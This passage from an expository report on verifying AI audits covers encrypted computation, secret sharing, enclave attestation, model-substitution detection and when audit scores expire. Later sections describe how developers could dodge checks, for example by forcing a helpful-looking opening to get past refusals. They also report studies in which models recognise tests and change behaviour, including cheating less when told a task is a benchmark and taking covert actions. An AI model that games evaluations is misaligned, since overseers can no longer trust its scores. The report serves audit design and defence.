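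Small medical models are a better fit. Suppose a company sells a formula that predicts a patient's risk by multiplying each measurement by a weight and adding the results. A hospital could send encrypted measurements and receive an encrypted risk score that only it can read. The company can leave its own weights unencrypted, and multiplying by a small unencrypted number adds little noise. In the toy version, multiplying 7,019 by 3 raises the remainder only from 12 to 36, and the hospital reads the correct digit, 6.

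Even with encryption, the company would still need to limit how many scores it gave out, because a customer with enough scores could solve for the weights, as someone could with the tiny model 2x₁ + 3x₂.

### Splitting secrets between parties

In multi-party computation, the parties can split every secret number into random shares. Adding is easy because each party adds its own shares. Multiplying is harder, and a common method uses three extra numbers that nobody knows in full.

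Suppose an auditor has a secret measurement, 4, and a developer has a secret weight, 2. They want to calculate 4 × 2 without revealing either number. Before they start, a separate procedure gives them shares of two random numbers, 7 and 9, and of their product, 63.

| | Full value | Developer's share | Auditor's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement | 4 | 1 | 3 |
| Weight | 2 | 5 | −3 |
| First random number, a | 7 | 3 | 4 |
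| Second random number, b | 9 | 5 | 4 |
| Their product | 63 | 20 | 43 |

Each party subtracts its share of a from its share of the measurement and announces the result. The two results add up to 4 − 7 = −3. They do the same with the weight and b to get 2 − 9 = −7. These differences hide the measurement and the weight, because neither party knows a or b. Each party then calculates

−3 × its share of b − 7 × its share of a + its share of the product.

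The developer gets −15 − 21 + 20 = −16, and the auditor gets −12 − 28 + 43 = 3. One of them also adds −3 × −7 = 21. The total is −16 + 3 + 21 = 8, which is 4 × 2. Real protocols do this modulo a large number so that the differences reveal nothing.

The arithmetic is simple, but the parties have to exchange messages for each round of multiplications, and comparing two secret numbers usually takes several rounds. Suppose a language model has 80 layers, each layer needs 50 exchanges, and an exchange takes 10 milliseconds. One token would take 40 seconds, and a 500-token answer more than five and a half hours. Processing 1,000 prompts together would take less than 1,000 times as long, but the parties would have to send much more data in each exchange.

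Hospitals can use the same method to calculate statistics or risk scores from records they keep in separate places. As with masked sums, the method does not show that their records are correct, and anyone who obtains all the shares can read everything.

Homomorphic encryption and multi-party computation may also help auditors verify which model a developer is running. Pal and colleagues argue that a method for keeping prompts private can make this check possible with little extra computation. The auditor could send 50 harmless prompts to the public service, save the answers, and mix the same prompts into the encrypted test. The developer could not tell these prompts from the secret ones. If it used a different model for a randomly chosen 10% of the prompts, it would avoid all 50 known ones only about 0.5% of the time. The auditor would have to allow for small differences between the encrypted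 calculation and the public service.

### Audit jobs small enough to do now

The biology test on a 70-billion-parameter model takes about 35 million billion multiplications if each prompt and answer use 500 tokens. A simple classifier with 1,000 weights needs only a million to score 1,000 examples. An auditor should therefore look for a part of the audit that requires little computation.

| Question | Suitable method | What comes out | What it leaves open |
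|---|---|---|---|
| Have the auditor's prompts leaked into the training data? | Private list matching | The number of matches | Whether the developer entered all of its data |
| Does a small misuse detector catch the auditor's secret examples? | Homomorphic encryption or multi-party computation | The number it flagged | Whether customers' conversations go through the same detector |
| How many banned accounts do two developers have in common? | Private list matching | The number of shared accounts | People who used different names or addresses |

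Private list matching is a form of multi-party computation that needs no language model. Each party disguises entries by raising them to a secret exponent, and applying both exponents gives the same result in either order. Suppose both lists contain an entry represented by the number 5, and the parties calculate modulo 23. The auditor's exponent is 3, so it sends the developer 10, which is 5³ modulo 23. The developer's exponent is 7, so it calculates 10⁷ and gets 14. For its own copy of the entry, the developer sends the auditor 17, which is 5⁷ modulo 23, and the auditor calculates 17³ and also gets 14. The matching results show that both lists contain the entry. Real systems use numbers so large that nobody can work back to the entry or the exponents.

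If the developer shuffles the auditor's entries before returning them, the auditor learns how many match but not which ones. The developer learns only how many entries the auditor has. With ordinary hashes, it could also learn which of its own documents match. To catch prompts with small changes, the parties can cut their texts into overlapping runs of eight words and match those. Changing one word then affects at most eight runs.

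The main limit is the size of the training data. A collection like the one in the EleutherAI audit, with 200,000 documents of about 1,000 words each, would produce about 200 million runs. A computer that could disguise 100,000 runs a second would finish in a little over half an hour. A frontier model's training data might produce 15 trillion runs, which would take the same computer almost five years to disguise. At 32 bytes per entry, the disguised list would take up about 480 terabytes. The parties could instead match only documents about biology, but the auditor would have to trust how the developer selected them.

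## Checking that the deployed model is the one that was audited

An audit result applies to one set of weights, running with particular instructions and tools. Customers cannot see which model answers them. A developer could pass the biology test with one model and sell another, and every proof and attestation from the test would still be valid.

*Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) defines model substitution as a company covertly serving a different model from the one it advertises. The usual motive is to save money. A company may send some requests to a smaller model, or serve a quantised copy, which stores each weight with fewer bits and so needs less memory. Song adds other ways to save, such as skipping layers, dropping the earlier parts of a long conversation, or reusing an old answer to a similar question. The company may also keep the weights but change the system prompt, the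 instructions it places before every customer's message. An engineer could do any of this by accident, by deploying the wrong version.

### A signed chain from the audit to the answer

*Attestable Audits*, the 2025 prototype for running safety benchmarks in enclaves, extends the evidence from the audit into everyday use. It has three stages, each inside an enclave:

1. Prepare. The developer loads its encrypted model, and the enclave makes a quantised copy. It signs a statement that links the hash of the original to the hash of the copy. A developer that doesn't need a smaller copy can skip this stage.
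2. Audit. The developer loads the model and the auditor loads a test that it has agreed with the regulator. The enclave runs the test, releases one overall result, and signs a statement that links the model, the test and the result. The statement goes into a public log.
3. Serve. A new enclave fetches the earlier statements from the log and loads the model. If the hash does not match, it shuts down. A user who sends an encrypted prompt receives the answer with a signed statement that links the model, the prompt, the answer and the audit result.

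A user who receives a dangerous answer could give that last statement to a regulator as evidence that the audited model wrote the answer. In another example from the paper, the operator of a self-driving car could prove in court after an accident that an audited model had been driving.

The first stage gives the weakest assurance, because its statement shows how the copy was made but not that the copy behaves like the original. The prototype used a copy of Llama-3.1-8B, a small public model from Meta, compressed to 4 bits per weight. The copy gave toxic answers to 12 of 500 prompts, and the uncompressed model to 13. Each rate is about 2.5%, with a margin of error of about 1.3 percentage points, so the test could easily have missed a change in safety. Auditing the version that customers will use is safer.

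### What the prototype cost

The prototype ran on Amazon's Nitro Enclaves, which use ordinary processors. Its designers gave the model 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, summarising and toxic chat. They compared running the model in the enclave with running it on the same number of processor cores outside an enclave and on a GPU.

| | Enclave | Same processor cores, no enclave | GPU, no enclave |
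|---|---|---|---|
| Bits per weight | 4 | 4 | 16 |
| Tokens per second | 1.84 | 2.04 | 202 |
| Price per 100,000 tokens | $5.80 | $2.61 | $0.12 |
| General-knowledge accuracy | 51.4% | 52.6% | 58.9% |
| Toxic answers | 2.4% | 2.0% | 2.6% |

The paper's summary puts the cost of running the benchmarks at 2.2 times that of ordinary processors and 21.7 times that of a GPU. The second figure compares ordinary processors, at $2.61, with the GPU, at $0.12. Running the benchmarks in the enclave cost $5.80, about 48 times as much as on the GPU.

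Most of the difference came from using ordinary processors for work that suits a GPU. Very little came from the encryption. The enclave ran only 10% slower than the same cores without it, but it needed a larger machine at twice the rent.

At these rates, a test with 1,000 prompts of 500 tokens each would take about three days in the enclave and cost $29, compared with 41 minutes and 60 cents on the GPU. An auditor could accept that for a model of this size, but the enclave would be too slow for customers, who would wait four and a half minutes for a single 500-token answer.

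Enclaves that include a GPU remove most of the overhead. The designers expected them to cut it to about fivefold, which now looks pessimistic. Song cites measurements on an H100 in which the enclave reduced speed by 2.9% with 64 requests at once and by 15.4% with one. A GPU also has room for the uncompressed 8-billion-parameter model, so the developer could skip the first stage. A busy service would still face delays because the design starts a fresh enclave for every user session, so that no prompts are left behind. Copying even the small model into the prototype's enclave took up to two minutes, so a company would have to keep many enclaves loaded in advance.

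A developer could also serve some customers from the enclave and the rest from ordinary machines. A signed answer doesn't show which model produced the unsigned ones, so customers or their software have to require a valid statement with every answer.

### Chains with more than two parties

The biology test has more participants than this design allows for, because a government laboratory owns 100 of the prompts and a regulator wants its own evidence. *Cove*, presented at ICML 2026, points out that each existing scheme builds its own protocol, so a new set of parties has to establish trust from scratch. It offers reusable steps instead, each of which runs in an enclave and produces a signed result that the next step can check.

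In the biology test, one step could combine the laboratory's prompts with the auditor's, another could run the test, and a third could serve customers only if the model's hash matched the hash attached to the score. The paper describes three uses, including one in which two parties verify the capabilities of each other's models, but it demonstrates only a confidential benchmark, run on Intel enclaves. A longer chain also gives an attacker more attestations to forge, and one forgery can invalidate every later step.

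### Checking random pieces of an answer

A developer that serves customers from chips without enclaves needs another method. FlashProve-Next, which Song published in November 2026, uses zero-knowledge proofs but checks only part of the computation behind each answer.

The developer first publishes a commitment to the model's complete configuration: the weights, the number format, the hidden system prompt and the rule for choosing each token. The model then answers customers as usual while software records its intermediate numbers. Afterwards, another program commits to that record, picks random pieces of the computation and proves that each piece is correct to within the normal rounding error. Anyone can check the proof on an ordinary processor. This method checks the model that answered the customer, whereas the original FlashProve proves the output of a copy of the model that uses whole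 numbers.

The tests so far used small models:

| Model | Samples | Total time to prove | Limits of the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, first version | 315 | 65 minutes | Older software on a consumer GPU |
| Qwen3-0.6B, current version | 153 | 9.5 minutes | Someone else must supply the random choices |
| Qwen3-4B | 6 | 4.6 minutes | Far too few samples for a strong guarantee |

The only full-strength proofs are for a model with 0.6 billion parameters. GLM-5.1, the model in Pour Demain's enclave test, has more than 1,000 times as many. A test on a 30-billion-parameter model proved only isolated pieces of the computation and revealed the weights involved.

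Proving an answer from that small model took about 103 times as long as producing it. Song therefore suggests proving about 1% of answers, chosen after the developer has committed to all of them. If a developer used the wrong model for 10% of its answers, each answer would have a 0.1% chance of both coming from the wrong model and being selected. The checks would then have a 63% chance of exposing the developer after 1,000 answers and a more than 99% chance after 5,000. This works against a developer that cheats often, but it would probably miss one that switched models for a single customer.

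The default threshold is a more serious limit. Song's guarantee applies only when at least half of the computation, or at least half of the generated tokens, is wrong. A developer could skip just under half of the work on every answer and stay below the threshold. The random samples might still catch this, but the auditor cannot count on it. Stricter thresholds require more samples: 615 for 30%, 981 for 20% and 2,073 for 10%. The 10% threshold would require about 6.6 times as much proving work as the default.

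Song chose the default with money-saving tricks in mind, and those usually affect most of the computation. In one experiment, a substitute model got at least 82% of it wrong. Changes that affect safety can be far smaller. For example, if a developer forced the first ten tokens of a 500-token answer to read like the start of a helpful reply, the model might continue in the same way instead of refusing. Only those ten tokens, 2% of the answer, would break the rule, because the committed model would have chosen the other 490 after that opening. Song says the method does not try to prevent small changes to the output, so an auditor worried about dangerous answers should not treat it as a substitute for a full proof.

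### Running the model again or comparing its answers

The check that takes the least compute is to have someone else run the same model on the same prompt. Song describes several versions of this. TOPLOC stores a 258-byte fingerprint of the model's activations for every 32 tokens, which the checker compares with a fresh run. DiFR repeats the random choices that produced the answer, and can distinguish a copy of the model quantized to 4 bits from the original almost perfectly.

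All of these methods need a checker who holds the weights and can read the whole conversation. A hospital that rents computers to run a public model can do both. Customers of a closed model don't have the weights, but a neutral host could keep the audited weights in an enclave and rerun the auditor's own harmless conversations there.

Other tests need only the text that a service returns. *KBF* (2026) uses the limits of a model's knowledge as a fingerprint to detect when a reseller passes off a cheaper model as an expensive one. It caught all 155 substitutions and raised no false alarms in 16 controls. But it needs a trustworthy official service for comparison, and in a frontier audit the official service is what the auditor is checking. The auditor could instead record the enclave's answers to harmless prompts, then send the same prompts to the public service every month and compare the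 answers.

Partial substitution is harder to detect. *API-TAIL* (2026) looks for individual answers that would be unusual for the claimed model. Its test detected the replacement of 10% of answers at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings, and wrongly flagged honest services up to 6.9% of the time. At that highest error rate, monthly testing would have about a 58% chance of flagging an honest developer at least once a year, so a positive result should lead to a closer inspection before any penalty.

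A developer can also cheat on these tests if it can tell which prompts come from the auditor. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) warns that a company could send unusual-looking queries to the genuine model and everything else to a substitute. The auditor's prompts should therefore resemble ordinary traffic and come from ordinary accounts.

### Instructions, tools and filters

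Even a perfect check of the weights does not cover other parts of the system a customer uses, such as the system prompt and tools. The same model may refuse a question about a pathogen under one system prompt and answer it under another that describes every user as a licensed researcher. With a search tool, it may find a laboratory procedure that it could not have written without one.

The signed record can cover some of this. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (Bicakci, 2026) describes a signed record designed for a funding agency that uses a language model to help score applications. For each application, the record identifies the model, the scoring rules, the prompt template and the exact text the model received. An applicant who appeals can have an independent body check that the agency used the rules it had announced, without learning those rules.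 Bicakci notes that this does not certify that the decision was good.

A developer could sign the same details for a chatbot. It is better to hash the system prompt's template than the finished text, because many system prompts contain the date or the customer's name, which would make the hash change constantly. Safety filters need their own entry because they are often separate models, which Song's commitment to the main model does not cover.

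Tools are harder to verify. A hash can show that the developer still offers the same search tool, but not that the web still contains the same pages. The audit report for a model with a search tool should record the date of the test and whether the tool was on. A test in an enclave without a network connection measures only what the model can do alone.

### Models that recognise a test

Keeping the prompts secret from the developer doesn't hide them from the model, which has to read them. If the model detects a test and behaves differently, its score will be misleading even though the enclave reports it accurately.

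Models are good at recognising tests when asked to. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) asked 12 models which of 746 conversations came from tests and which from real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing would score 0.5, and each company's newest model did better than its older ones. Chow (2026) reports in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to ‘game’ safety tests* that Chinese models went from showing almost no sign of recognising tests to nearly the level of American models within months.

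A model's ability to recognise a test matters only if it changes what the model does, and the evidence is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites one study in which adding or deleting a model's remarks about being tested had at most small effects on the answers of public reasoning models. In Apollo Research's experiment on o3, however, the same kind of edit nearly doubled the rate of covert actions. In Anthropic's own audits of Claude Mythos 5.2, internal signals linked test awareness to a concrete choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema complains in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) that the company barely estimates how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

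It is not obvious whether a model will behave better or worse in tests than in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared OpenAI's safety tests of agents with similar situations in real use, and all six models studied did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test did. A correct description of the purpose shifted the results in the opposite direction from a false one.

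In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the blogger peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it to cheat. Adding a line that said the task belonged to a benchmark of agent behaviour cut the cheating rate from 34% to 7%. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The line told the model that the task was a test and also hinted at what the test measured. The experiment took a couple of days and peralice calls it very tentative, but it suggests that a finding about one version may not hold for the next.

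An auditor therefore cannot correct a score by assuming that the model was on its best behaviour. In at least one case an outside evaluator declined to give an alignment assessment at all, because the model seemed to recognise the test, as *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports. That is reasonable when the question is how the model behaves unobserved. The biology test asks something narrower, and the auditor can still learn a good deal by measuring how sensitive the score is:

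- Inside the enclave, the model could try to sort the auditor's prompts from ordinary conversations, as in Li and colleagues' study. If it does little better than guessing, test recognition is less of a worry.
- The enclave could run the test three times: as written, with a line that gives its true purpose, and with a line that gives a false one. The specification has to allow for these runs in advance. A wide spread between the three scores would mean that none of them is a reliable guide to normal use.
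- The auditor could compare the score with the rate of dangerous answers in the developer's usage logs, using remote execution and differential privacy to protect customers.

The third check is the most informative, because it measures the behaviour that the test is supposed to predict. It is also the hardest to arrange and cannot be done before release. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) argues that a safety claim should be limited to the conditions in which the behaviour was measured. For the biology test, the claim would be that the model gave usable help on N of 1,000 prompts in an enclave, with no tools and no conversation history.

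### When a change voids the result

The specification should list in advance which changes void a score, because a developer may update its service every few weeks and will be inclined to call each update minor. Under one workable rule, the score covers only the configuration in the signed record, and a change to any item in that configuration suspends the score until the auditor has done the check in the table.

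| Change after the audit | Status of the score | What the auditor does |
|---|---|---|
| Any further training or editing of the weights | Void | Repeats the full test |
| A quantised copy or a new number format | Void for the new version | Tests that version in full |
| A new tool, or a weaker or missing safety filter | Void | Repeats the full test with the new set-up |
| Rewording of the system prompt, or new settings for choosing tokens | Suspended | Runs a short test |
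| New chips or serving software with the same weights | Suspended | Compares answers to harmless prompts, then runs a short test if they differ |
| More machines of the same kind | Valid | Checks the signed record |
| Evidence that the model recognises the test | In doubt | Rewrites the prompts and measures the effect |

A short test might use 200 of the 1,000 prompts, chosen at random after the developer has committed to the new configuration. If the original score was 30%, the margin of error on the difference between the two scores is about 7 percentage points, so a rise to 35% could go unnoticed. The auditor should compare each new score with the last full test, not the last short one. Otherwise, five updates could each add 4 points and pass the check, raising the score from 30% to 50%.

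The score should also expire, perhaps after six months, even if the developer changes nothing. People keep finding new ways to get past a model's safeguards, and an older test cannot measure how well the model resists them.
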